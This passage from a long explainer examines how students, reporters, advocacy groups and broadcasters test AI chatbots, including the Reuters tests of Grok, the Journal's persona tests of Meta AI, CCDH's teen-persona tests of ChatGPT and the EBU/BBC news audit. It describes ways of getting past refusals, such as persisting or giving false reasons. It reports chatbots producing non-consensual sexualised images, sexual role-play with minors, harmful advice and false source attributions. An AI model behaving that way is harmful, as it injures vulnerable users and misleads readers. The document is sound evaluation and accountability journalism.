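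Suppose both programs work, and both users agree that the long answer is clearer and more human, while the short one fits better into their work and is easier to read. If the other qualities are tied, the beginner prefers the long answer by 10 to 3 and the developer prefers the short one by 6 to 4, even though they agree about each quality.

The same reversal appeared in comparisons between GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o on the original problems, where GPT-5.1 won 9% of comparisons for the beginner and 88% for the developer. Six graduate students checked a small sample that included this pair, and they agreed with the model judges 89% of the time on the original problems. But the researchers had picked comparisons that were easier to judge, and the students didn't compare GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B.

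A student who prefers a chatbot because it explains every step may give good advice to other beginners but poor advice to an engineer. Her review is more useful if she says what she already knew about the subject and what she wanted from the answer.

### Teenagers as auditors

Several research projects have had teenagers test AI products, rather than adults posing as teenagers. For *Rapid Testing, Duck Lips, and Tilted Cameras* (2026), Vogelstein, Konda and colleagues gave seven high-school students phones in autumn 2023 and asked them to explore TikTok's generative AI filters, then to break one. The students tried 189 filters in 31 minutes. They made about three changes per filter, altering the camera's angle or distance 271 times and their facial expressions 213 times, and pointing the phone at other people, drawings or pictures 130 times.

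Some of this was more methodical than it looked. One girl pursed her lips and tilted her head the same way for filter after filter, which kept the input roughly constant. Another ran through 27 filters in under four minutes, then spent more than ten minutes on a single one. The study shows that teenagers can search a product widely and quickly. It doesn't show how well the filters work, because Vogelstein and colleagues counted what the students did, not how often the filters failed.

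In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared teenagers' judgements with their own. In the week before the 2024 US presidential election, 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 tried to break an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search bar suggestions. An output counted as broken if a teenager thought it was wrong, disagreed with it or considered it potentially harmful. The teenagers logged 32 such cases, and the researchers agreed with all of them. The teenagers later wrote 20 longer reports, and the researchers saw harm in 19.

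This agreement shows that the teenagers raised few false alarms, at least under such a broad definition, but not how many faults they missed. Most of them had some computing experience, so other teenagers might do less well.

Several participants found faults by testing subjects they knew well. A girl who crocheted noticed that the stitches in a generated garment weren't recognisable, and another who knew a lot about sharks saw that the generator had drawn the wrong species. Two teenagers at different tables typed "brain rot", and one explained that only people her age used the term. An adult writing test questions might not have thought of it.

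Halfway through the two-hour workshop, the researchers gave a 15-minute lesson on bias, with examples such as image results for "secretary". The teenagers then tried to break the same three tools again:

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts about identity, such as race or gender | 11% | 48% |
| Problems that were harmful bias | 35% | 70% |
| Problems that were misinformation | 40% | 23% |

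The percentages mainly reflect a change in what the teenagers were looking for, since the tools almost certainly did not become twice as biased in 15 minutes. A teacher who introduces an assignment with examples of bias should expect the class to find more bias, and should tell readers about the introduction.

### An audit with 1,200 images

*Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week workshop in summer 2024 with 14 teenagers aged 14 and 15. In the first week, they designed TikTok filters and audited one another's. Each group averaged about 30 tests, which the researchers considered too few for strong conclusions. In the second week, the whole group audited the image model behind TikTok's tool for making filters.

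The idea for the audit came from one boy's experiment. He gave the model a photo of a Black woman with the prompt "tennis player", and it returned a white woman. With "basketball player", it returned a Black man. The group then tested whether the model reinforced stereotypes about occupations. They followed the five steps that *Learning About Algorithm Auditing in Five Steps* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2025) presents as a way to teach auditing: forming a hypothesis, choosing the inputs, running the tests, analysing the results and reporting them.

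The teenagers chose 25 occupations and put each into four prompts, such as "A tired carpenter". They applied every prompt to the same 12 photos from the researchers and kept the model's settings constant. This produced 1,200 images, or 48 per occupation. Because every occupation used the same photos, the choice of photos can't explain why the images of carpenters differed from those of receptionists.

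The teenagers worked in small groups to analyse the images. The researchers later scored the whole set themselves:

| Result | Teenagers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenters who looked like men | 91.7% | 94% |
| Rappers who looked masculine | 96% | 96% |
| Fast-food workers who looked feminine | 80% | 75% |
| Nail technicians who looked feminine | 87% | 75% |
| Priests who looked like men | 100% | 83% |

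If the researchers and the teenagers both scored all 48 images of carpenters, their totals differed by one. The gap for priests is larger, possibly in part because the researchers could call an image ambiguous, while the teenagers who scored the priests used only "male" and "female". The 87% figure for nail technicians comes from one group, and others reported only that all the images looked more feminine.

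Five of the six groups of teenagers also reported that the model changed people's ages, for example by adding wrinkles to senators, though their hypothesis hadn't mentioned age. Professional audits of such models rarely examine age. When the researchers looked for wrinkles and grey hair, they found a change in 47% of the images, compared with a change of apparent race in 13%.

One group saw that "older" was a matter of opinion and decided to count visible signs such as wrinkles. The researchers had a similar problem when three of them scored 240 images for lighter or darker skin and agreed only about half the time. They replaced that category with changes in apparent race, so they never directly checked one teenager's finding that every rapper had darker skin than in the original photo. They did find that the rapper prompts changed a person's apparent race in 60% of images.

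Morales-Navarro and colleagues scored the images the teenagers made, so the comparison tests the teenagers' counting. A replication would need new images. The teenagers analysed only 13 of the 25 occupations, and one pair said they had picked those with "the most physical change". The average effect across all 25 was probably smaller than the teenagers' reports suggest.

The results also depend on a setting called prompt strength, which the group had left at 0.5. One boy reran some tests at 1.0 and saw gender changes that hadn't appeared before. Students auditing a consumer app may not be able to see or control such a setting.

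### What a class can add

Suppose 25 students each ask a chatbot the same question once, from their own accounts. If 10% of answers contain a certain error, there is a 93% chance that at least one student sees it. One person asking 25 times would have the same chance of seeing it, but the class also tests the question across 25 accounts with different memories and settings. Classmates are likely to resemble one another more than they resemble the public, though.

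Students have to question the AI product before they compare results. In the workshop run by Solyst and colleagues, one teenager typed "future president" and got a picture of one candidate. She showed the others, and several then tried election prompts. Sharing a discovery helps students find more faults, but the later tests are no longer independent of the first. A class could get both benefits if students first asked the standard question in silence and then explored together.

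The students should also record their subscription plans. Many may have only a free plan, but companies sometimes give paid ones away. The Pennsylvania Gazette describes Google representatives offering University of Pennsylvania students a free year of Gemini Pro. A class there might test a mixture of free and paid versions without noticing.

Students' inexperience is useful for studying how a chatbot responds to newcomers, but it is a weakness when they judge the product after a few tries. The *Gazette* also quotes a first-year engineering student who had lost faith in ChatGPT after using it only a little. She may have been right about it, but she couldn't know from a few bad answers whether they were typical.

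Next year's class can repeat the assignment with the same questions. If the new students report fewer errors, the chatbot may have improved, or the students may be more lenient. The teacher can check by mixing some of last year's answers, undated, in with the new ones before the students score them. If the new students find fewer errors in the old answers than last year's class did, at least part of the drop comes from the scoring.

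Student work often receives less editing than a newspaper column. Mahoney's article misspells ChatGPT's name twice, which is harmless, but it also omits the test date and ChatGPT version, which an editor could have asked for. Neither Mahoney nor the DH340 student reports asking a company to respond, and Krauss and Schejtman don't either. A class could assign one student to check every quotation against the transcripts and another to send the failures to the company before publication.

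## Reporters who pose as other users to test safeguards

A reporter using her own adult account can't see how a chatbot treats a 13-year-old. In a persona test, she poses as a child to check whether the product gives children any stricter answers the company has promised them. The teenage auditors described above tested products as themselves, but no responsible newsroom would ask a child to find out whether a chatbot gives advice on self-harm, so adults do these tests.

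Testers create personas in several ways, and each tests a different safeguard. Registering an account with a child's date of birth shows whether the product uses the age it has on file. Stating an age in the chat shows whether the model responds to what the user tells it. A tester can also keep her own age and invent a situation, such as wanting a joke at the expense of a colleague who would object. A product may handle one of these well and another badly, so a review should specify which the tester used.

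Adults posing as teenagers can be unconvincing, for example because they don't know the slang. An account opened for the test also has no history, unlike a real teenager's. And a persona test shows how the product responds to one kind of user, but not that the persona caused the response. To show that, the tester needs to give the same prompts to a second account that differs only in age.

### Nine reporters and Grok

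Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. At the end of December 2025, many X users began asking Grok's public account to edit photos of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or undressed. In mid-January, X announced that it would block Grok from making sexualised images in public posts. Nine reporters then tested whether the chatbot would still produce them. Reuters published their results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026).

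The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a test by six male and three female reporters in the United States and Britain. They uploaded photos of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They claimed that the photos were of friends, colleagues or strangers who hadn't agreed. The reporters had in fact consented, so nobody outside the test became a victim. Their consent also mattered legally, because people in Britain can be prosecuted for creating such images without it.

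| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Grok produced a sexualised image | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |
| 95% Wilson interval | 70% to 90% | 53% to 80% |

In 31 of the 45 successful cases in the first batch, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that they would use the image to degrade the person. Calculating exact rates would require the number of prompts that contained each warning. But only ten prompts in the batch failed, so even if all ten had included the warning about vulnerability, Grok would still have met 31 of 41 such requests, or 76%. The warnings may have made some difference, but they didn't stop most of the images.

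Grok didn't produce the requested image in 24 cases across the two batches, and it returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven of them. In the other 17, it gave no response, showed a generic error, or generated pictures of different people who appeared to be artificial. Filters may have caused some of these failures, and technical faults may have caused others. If all 17 were technical faults, Grok refused only 7 of the 81 requests it properly processed, or about 9%.

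Reuters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. The strength of this comparison depends on how many prompts each rival received, but if a rival refused ten out of ten, the upper 95% bound on its true compliance rate would be 26%, still far below Grok's. The refusals also show that a chatbot can recognise such requests, so offering image editing didn't make Grok's answers unavoidable.

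The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok didn't produce any, so the test can't show how Grok would have handled those requests. xAI repeatedly replied to detailed questions with "Legacy Media Lies" and didn't dispute any particular image or count.

### Whether Grok had improved by the second batch

The share of requests that Grok met fell by 14 percentage points in two weeks, which could easily be chance. The usual test divides the fall by its standard error, using the combined rate of 74 in 98:

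$$z=\frac{0.818-0.674}{\sqrt{0.755\times0.245\left(\frac{1}{55}+\frac{1}{43}\right)}}\approx1.6$$

If nothing had changed, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 10% of the time, so it does not meet the usual 5% standard, which requires a z of at least 1.96. By Miller's formula, a tester would need about 140 prompts per batch for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size.

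The calculation also treats the prompts as independent, but some were follow-ups in the same conversation. If the prompts came in conversations of three, with a correlation of 0.3 between the results in each, the z would drop to about 1.3. A second batch with harder requests could also lower the rate even if Grok stayed the same. Reuters was right to say that it couldn't tell whether changes at the company or randomness explained the difference.

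The second batch is better evidence on the narrower question of whether xAI's safeguards worked. According to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*, xAI's lawyers later told an Amsterdam court that stringent safeguards had been in place since 20 January. The reporters made their second batch of requests a week after that date, and Grok still met 29 of 43. The safeguards may have helped, but they didn't prevent this kind of image.

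### How much Grok actually posted

The Reuters test can't show how common such images were on X, because that depends on what millions of other people asked for. Conger, Freedman and Thompson investigated this for *The New York Times* by examining the images Grok had posted publicly (*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026).

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The *Times* reporters analysed 525,000 of them with two AI models, one to find images containing women and one to classify those images as sexual or not. The reporters also checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

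The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online hate, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from roughly the same period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives its count of sexualised images as 12,995, or 65%. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) adds another estimate, based on more than 20,000 images:

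| Estimate by | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | 53% |

With a random sample of 20,000, sampling error would change CCDH's 65% by less than one percentage point either way, so the gap between the estimates must come mainly from what each group counted and how it classified the images. CCDH included men and children, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If roughly the same share applies to images, about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the *Times* figure.

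CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. It scaled this up to about 23,000 using a total of 4.6 million images, a figure that Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reports. Sampling error is proportionally larger for such a small count. It alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, without accounting for mistakes in judging a person's age.

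The 82% from Reuters and the 65% from CCDH measure different things. Reuters counted how many improper requests Grok fulfilled, while CCDH counted how many posted images were sexualised, whether or not the person shown had consented. Even if Grok had refused nine in ten sexual requests, most of the posted images could still have been sexual if enough people had asked. The CCDH images also date from before X's main restrictions, while Reuters ran its test after them.

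Outsiders could estimate prevalence only because Grok had posted the images publicly. Conger and colleagues got the totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They reported that after the restrictions, Grok's public account largely ignored requests for bikinis, while the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. Nobody outside the company can count those private images. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) partly addressed this problem by testing the app, the website and the X account separately. Even public data may be hard to get. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into such images.

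### Meta and the objection that tests are contrived

In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* described several months of tests on the chatbots in Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. The newspaper had learned that Meta staff were worried about how the chatbots treated minors. Its testers held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI, the company's own assistant, and with chatbots that other users had created. Some of the conversations were from Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

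In tests by the *Wall Street Journal*, Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors, even when the tester began by giving an age and a school grade. It often refused or changed the subject, but testers could regularly overcome this with little effort. The *Journal* didn't publish the number of conversations in which the safeguards failed, so its tests show that this happened repeatedly, but not how often.

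A Meta spokesman called this use of the product "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and spoke of people who spend hours manipulating it. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* reports Meta's figure that sexual content made up 0.02% of AI responses to users under 18 over 30 days.

Meta is right that the testers steered the conversations towards the subject, so their results can't be taken as typical. But the objection fits poorly with an internal note quoted by the *Journal*, in which a Meta employee wrote that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even when told that the user was 13. People familiar with the work also told the newspaper that users mostly turned to the AI personas for companionship, often with romantic overtones. That describes users of all ages, so it doesn't show what teenagers did, but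 it makes a romantic conversation a more realistic test.

The 0.02% figure also doesn't show how well the safeguard worked. If one in 1,000 responses to minors came in a conversation that had turned romantic, and the safeguard failed for 20% of them, sexual content would make up 0.02% of responses to minors. The share would be the same if only one in 5,000 came in such a conversation and the safeguard failed every time. Meta's figure and the *Journal*'s findings can therefore both be correct.

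A rate of one in 5,000 can still affect many children. Nearly a billion people were using Meta AI each month by May 2025, according to a letter from state attorneys general, but only Meta knows how many were minors and how many responses they received. If there were a million minors and each received 100 responses in a month, 0.02% would be 20,000 sexual responses. These could have gone to 20,000 children, or to 500 children 40 times each. A company that wants to show how rare the problem is should publish the number of minors affected as well as the percentage of responses.

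Outsiders would also need to know how Meta defined sexual content and whether it checked the classifications by hand. A count based on registered ages leaves out children who gave a false date of birth. It might also include testers, since the *Journal*'s accounts were registered to minors. The newspaper couldn't settle these questions with more test conversations, because it would be choosing those too.

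After the *Journal* shared its findings, Meta barred accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with Meta AI and restricted explicit audio in celebrities' voices. The newspaper tested again shortly before publication and found that Meta AI often still allowed such role-play when a user stated an age under 18. The change covered the age registered on the account but not an age given in the chat, and a tester using only one kind of persona would have missed this difference.

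### An advocacy group's 1,200 answers

In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published *Fake Friend*, a test of how ChatGPT treats vulnerable teenagers. CCDH has an interest in the result, because the report asks readers for donations and calls on lawmakers to bring chatbots under online safety laws, and alarming findings help with both. The group also has a history with Elon Musk, who owns an AI company and sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, but Conger and colleagues reported in January 2026 that an appeal was pending.

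In the ChatGPT app, CCDH researchers opened three free accounts registered to invented 13-year-olds and sent 20 prompts from each, on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, or alcohol and drugs. They recorded conversations of up to two hours. They then sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times, using GPT-4o at a temperature of 1. The researchers labelled 638 of the 1,200 API answers (53%) as harmful, meaning that they could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour.

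This larger part of the test didn't use the personas, and API requests don't come from an account with a teenager's date of birth, so the 53% figure can't show how ChatGPT treats users registered as 13. The app conversations can, but CCDH didn't compare them with conversations from an adult's account. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that ChatGPT didn't verify ages. If ChatGPT also ignored the registered age, an adult would have received much the same answers.

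In the API test, 24 of the 60 prompts never produced a harmful answer. The other 36 produced all 638 harmful answers in 720 attempts, an average rate of 89%. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, was therefore justified in calling the harmful answers reproducible. But because the 1,200 answers came from only 60 prompts, they are equivalent to at most about 80 independent answers for estimating the rate of harmful answers to such prompts in general. The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 42% to 64%, instead of 50% to 56%.

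The percentage also depends on the mix of prompts in the list, which included requests that a chatbot should clearly refuse from a child and questions that an adult might ask for ordinary reasons. CCDH printed the whole list, so other people can repeat the test or object to particular items.

In the app, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer, compared with 36 that did so at least once in 20 attempts through the API. CCDH suggests that hidden instructions in the app may have made ChatGPT more compliant. But the difference may come from the researchers' persistence, since in the app they held long conversations and, when ChatGPT refused, could give a false reason for asking and try again.

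CCDH staff did the labelling. A second researcher checked it and a third helped resolve disagreements. This reduces mistakes but doesn't correct for a shared view of what counts as harmful. The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT’s alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues* provides some outside support. It reports that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT often gave standard warnings but also offered detailed, personalised guidance on dangerous behaviour. OpenAI replied that it was still improving how the chatbot responds.

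In the report's introduction, Ahmed describes the failures as deliberately designed features, not random bugs, but counting harmful answers can't establish what the company intended.

Better Internet for Kids (2026) reports that the share of harmful responses rose from 43% to 53% when CCDH put the same questions to GPT-5. But CCDH's original report had already found 53% with GPT-4o, so the 43% must come from a different run or a different way of counting. Compared with the original figure, GPT-5's share is unchanged.

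Reports of a newer CCDH test, carried out with CNN, also differ. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes testers who posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots. Eight of the chatbots would help plan an attack. Desmarais (2026) gives eight of nine chatbots and nine scenarios. Better Internet for Kids mentions accounts in both the United States and Ireland, so the 18 scenarios may be the same nine in each country, but that wouldn't explain the different number of chatbots. The original report is a better source for such figures.

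### What regulators did with the tests

The clearest case of officials relying on a press test came a month after the *Journal*'s story. On 27 May 2025, representatives of 28 American states wrote to Meta in a letter published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025). The letter describes several of the test conversations in detail and cites the *Journal* repeatedly in its footnotes. But the officials didn't treat the tests as proof. They wrote that they would not tolerate it if Meta AI was exposing children to such content, and they asked six questions.

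The questions covered whether Meta had removed safeguards, which features were still available, and whether it planned to restrict them. None were about how many minors had received sexual responses, although Meta could obtain that number and the newspaper couldn't.

A second letter, from 44 attorneys general to 12 AI companies in August 2025, drew on more than the tests. Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'* reports that it mentioned the *Journal*'s investigation. The official announcement, Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), emphasises internal Meta documents more, which authorised chatbots to flirt with children. Such documents can show what a company decided to allow, which persona tests cannot. The letter also said the companies had "immediate access to data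 about user interactions".

Other events followed the tests but have no clear connection to them. Days after the *Journal*'s story, 404 Media's *Instagram is blocking minors from accessing chatbot platform AI Studio* reported a new barrier between teenagers and user-created chatbots. The barrier may not have been a response to the story, because the *Journal* had reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved such a barrier after staff lobbied for it in late 2024. In spring 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had failed to protect children online. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) credits its affiliated researchers with providing critical evidence in that trial.

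Several officials acted on Grok before Reuters published its findings, in response to the flood of public images. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and the European Commission announced an investigation of X on 26 January. Thirty-five state attorneys general had also written to xAI. The Reuters test mattered more for what came next, because Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had welcomed X's restrictions, and the Philippines and Malaysia had lifted their blocks on Grok. The reporters showed that the restrictions had left a large gap, but Ofcom said only that its existing investigation was continuing.

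A Dutch court issued a ban in late March 2026, seven weeks after the Reuters story, but it relied on a different test, by Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit that fights online sexual abuse and had sued X and xAI. On 9 March, the companies wrote to Offlimits and categorically denied that Grok still allowed such material. The same day, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video of a real person from a single photo, and Grok didn't check for consent. According to Tech Policy Press, the case depended on whether the companies had made such content impossible, as they claimed. One successful attempt was enough to cast doubt on that claim, so the court didn't need to know how often Grok failed.

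xAI raised its own version of the objection that tests are contrived. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports its argument that it couldn't stop all abuse and shouldn't be punished for what malicious users did. The court disagreed. As the European Audiovisual Observatory summarises the ruling, X and xAI had to prevent unlawful outputs even though other people entered the prompts. According to The Star's *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images* (2026), the court set a fine of €100,000 for each day that they failed to comply.

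## Newsroom audits with fixed question sets

To measure how often chatbots get the news wrong, a newsroom has to ask many questions and score every answer by the same rules, whereas the Dutch court in the Grok case needed only one successful attempt. One of the largest such audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

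Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. Their journalists, 271 in all, rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The same ratings can also produce very different figures:

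| What counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| The same, if eight in ten questions went to ChatGPT and the rest were split evenly | 38% |
| The same, without Gemini | 34% |
| A significant problem with general factual accuracy | 17% |

The EBU and BBC published the top two figures, and the others follow from their results for each product. All five are correct, but the 45% does not mean that nearly half of the answers were false.

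### Choosing the questions

The project team started from the BBC audience's most common searches, added data from the EBU, and kept the 30 questions that the most broadcasters had covered. These questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The team didn't choose questions for their difficulty or try to make the chatbots fail. This is a sensible way to estimate a rate for ordinary use, although people may ask chatbots different things than they search for.

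The difficulty of the question still had a large effect. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found a significant problem in 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The rate averaged 44% for the six worst questions and 15% for the six best. An auditor who asked only the six worst would have reported a rate about three times as high as one who asked only the six best, even with the same chatbots.

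The broadcasters also had to agree on the questions well in advance, so fewer of them covered developing stories. The EBU and BBC note that chatbots are known to struggle with such stories, so the error rate for breaking news may be higher than the audit suggests.

### Putting them to the chatbots

Each question went into a new chat, with a sentence in front of it such as "Use NPR sources where possible." The broadcasters wanted to see how the chatbots treated their journalism, but few ordinary users would type that sentence, and it may have caused much of the trouble with Gemini:

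| Product | Any significant problem | Sourcing | General factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini did worst overall because of its sourcing. In 54% of its answers, it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or that nobody could verify, while none of the other products did so in more than 4%. For example, Gemini told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that it was giving the causes of the Los Angeles fires "according to CBC News", then listed five sources, none of them from CBC. Gemini had the fewest significant problems with general accuracy, but including errors in direct quotes, which the journalists rated separately, puts the rate for all four products between 18% and 22%.

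The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have said it was using the requested broadcaster's sources without actually doing so. If so, a user who left out the request would see fewer false attributions. But 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page, which is harder to explain by the request. Rerunning a few hundred of the questions without the request would have shown how much it affected the answers.

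Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from collecting their articles but lifted the blocks for the test. The chatbots therefore had access to journalism they might otherwise have lacked. This probably improved their answers, so ordinary users may have received worse ones on some subjects.

### Scoring and combining the scores

The journalists rated each answer without knowing which chatbot had written it. They assessed its accuracy and sourcing, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it gave enough context, and whether it editorialised by adding a judgement that the cited source didn't contain. On each point they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

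An answer with a significant problem on any one of these points counts towards the 45%. If the problems occurred independently, with rate $p_k$ for criterion $k$, the combined rate would be

$$1-\prod_k (1-p_k)$$

If the problems had occurred independently, failure rates of 20% for accuracy, 31% for sourcing, 6% for opinion, 14% for context and about 5% for editorialising would mean that 58% of answers had at least one problem. The real figure was 45% because several problems often occurred in the same answer. Since an answer is counted if it fails any criterion, adding criteria can raise the total but cannot lower it. If the EBU and BBC had added a sixth criterion that 10% of the answers failed, the total could have risen to as much as 55%.

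The error rate also depends on which answers are counted. The journalists found significant errors in the quotations of 12% of the answers that contained quotations. Those flawed answers made up about 5% of all answers.

### Whether the journalists agreed

Two careful journalists may disagree about whether an omission is minor or could mislead someone. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers really has a significant problem, and a rater catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest. The rate that the rater reports is then

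$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

If 30% of the answers have problems, a strict rater who catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the good answers will report problems in 42.5% of all answers. A lenient rater who catches 70% and wrongly flags 5% will report problems in 24.5%.

The EBU and BBC tried to prevent this with written and video briefings, definitions, and examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" problems. Project teams then checked whether evidence supported each problem rated significant. This check would remove false alarms but do little to find problems the journalists had missed, except in sourcing, which the teams checked separately.

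The methodology gives no statistic for how well the journalists agreed. The percentage of agreement alone wouldn't be enough, especially for rare problems. Suppose two journalists each flag 6 of 100 answers for confusing opinion with fact, and only one answer is on both lists. They agree on 90 answers. But if each had picked six at random, they would have agreed on about 89, so Krippendorff's alpha, the measure described earlier, is only about 0.1.

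The results give some reason to worry about this. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each set of ratings covered about 120 answers, so if the true rate were 45% everywhere, results would usually fall between 36% and 54%. The wider range must reflect more than chance. The EBU and BBC say possible reasons include the language, the broadcaster's online presence and how the journalists used the scale.

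Language probably explains part of it. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, audited ten chatbots in seven languages. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims or gave no answer more than half of the time in Russian and Chinese, and did better in English. English isn't always safer, though. According to tportal's *Istraživanje pokazalo*, the French newspaper *Les Echos* reported that the chatbot from the French company Mistral repeated false claims about France and the Macrons 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. Mistral replied that the problems affected versions of its chatbot both with and without web search.

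The broadcasters could have measured how strictly they scored answers without much extra work. Four of them (the BBC, CBC, Deutsche Welle and NPR) worked in English, so each could have scored the same 30 answers.

One of the audit's examples has a similar weakness. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Trump's trade war was mainly aimed at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that it was mainly aimed at the European Union. The EBU and BBC say the answer seems to depend on the prompt. It may, but the answers also came from different chatbots, which could explain the difference.

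### Testing again

The BBC had run a smaller audit of the same four products in December 2024. From that audit to the later one, the share of answers with a significant problem in the BBC's own data fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. If the answers are independent, a fall this large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The smaller fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could easily be due to chance.

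Even the larger fall doesn't prove that the chatbots improved. The BBC tested paid versions of at least three of the products in 2024 and free versions in 2025, which should have worsened the results if it had any effect. The new question list also had fewer developing stories, which should have improved them. The auditors could have separated the effects by keeping some timeless questions from the old list and comparing only the answers to those.

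The EBU said in its press release (EBU, 2025) that it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the 2025 figures, so the EBU had probably not published a newer round by July 2026. The products have changed a great deal since the original research. ChatGPT's default model had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 before the report came out.

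An audit is easier to repeat when its questions don't go out of date. In 2024, the Reuters Institute made 4,500 requests for news headlines in repeated waves. A request for the latest headlines can stay the same while the right answer changes, so it doesn't become easier over time, as a question about an old story does once newspapers have explained it. The professor in Québec described earlier likewise asked for the day's main news every morning.

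The Québec test shows that one person can collect several hundred scored items without a budget for hundreds of journalists. A single scorer also avoids the differences in strictness that complicate the EBU and BBC's results. But the finding that 47% of items summarised the news accurately depends on one person's judgement, with nothing to compare it to. The professor could have asked a colleague to score every tenth item.

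### The Tow Center's excerpts

Some tasks have a single right answer, so scoring them takes little judgement. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in Columbia Journalism Review. The two researchers, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar (named in FlowingData's *Testing citation skills and overconfidence of AI chatbots*, 2025), gave eight AI search tools passages from news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, original publisher, date and web address.

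An audit reported by Search Engine Land used ten randomly chosen articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 200 articles and 1,600 queries. The AI tools tested gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity was wrong on 37% of its 200 queries, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 44%.

The random choice of articles is a strength, because the researchers couldn't favour passages that had already fooled a chatbot. But the combined rate weights all eight tools equally, and they include two versions each of Perplexity and Grok, so the companies behind them count double.

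The bigger limitation is that the tools in the Tow Center's test had to trace someone else's paragraph to one particular article, and failed if they found the wrong one. The full headline of *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) adds "when they cite sources", but the tools weren't choosing sources to support their own answers. By contrast, a person who asks why the price of petrol has risen can get a good answer from any of many articles.

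Requiring four correct details also makes the task harder. A tool that got each detail right 80% of the time would get all four right only 41% of the time, if the details were independent. Someone trying to find the source of a paragraph in a screenshot has good reason to take the Tow Center's rate seriously. For other users, it shows that these tools could confidently name the wrong source, since Nolan reports that they rarely indicated uncertainty.

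### NewsGuard's three kinds of prompt

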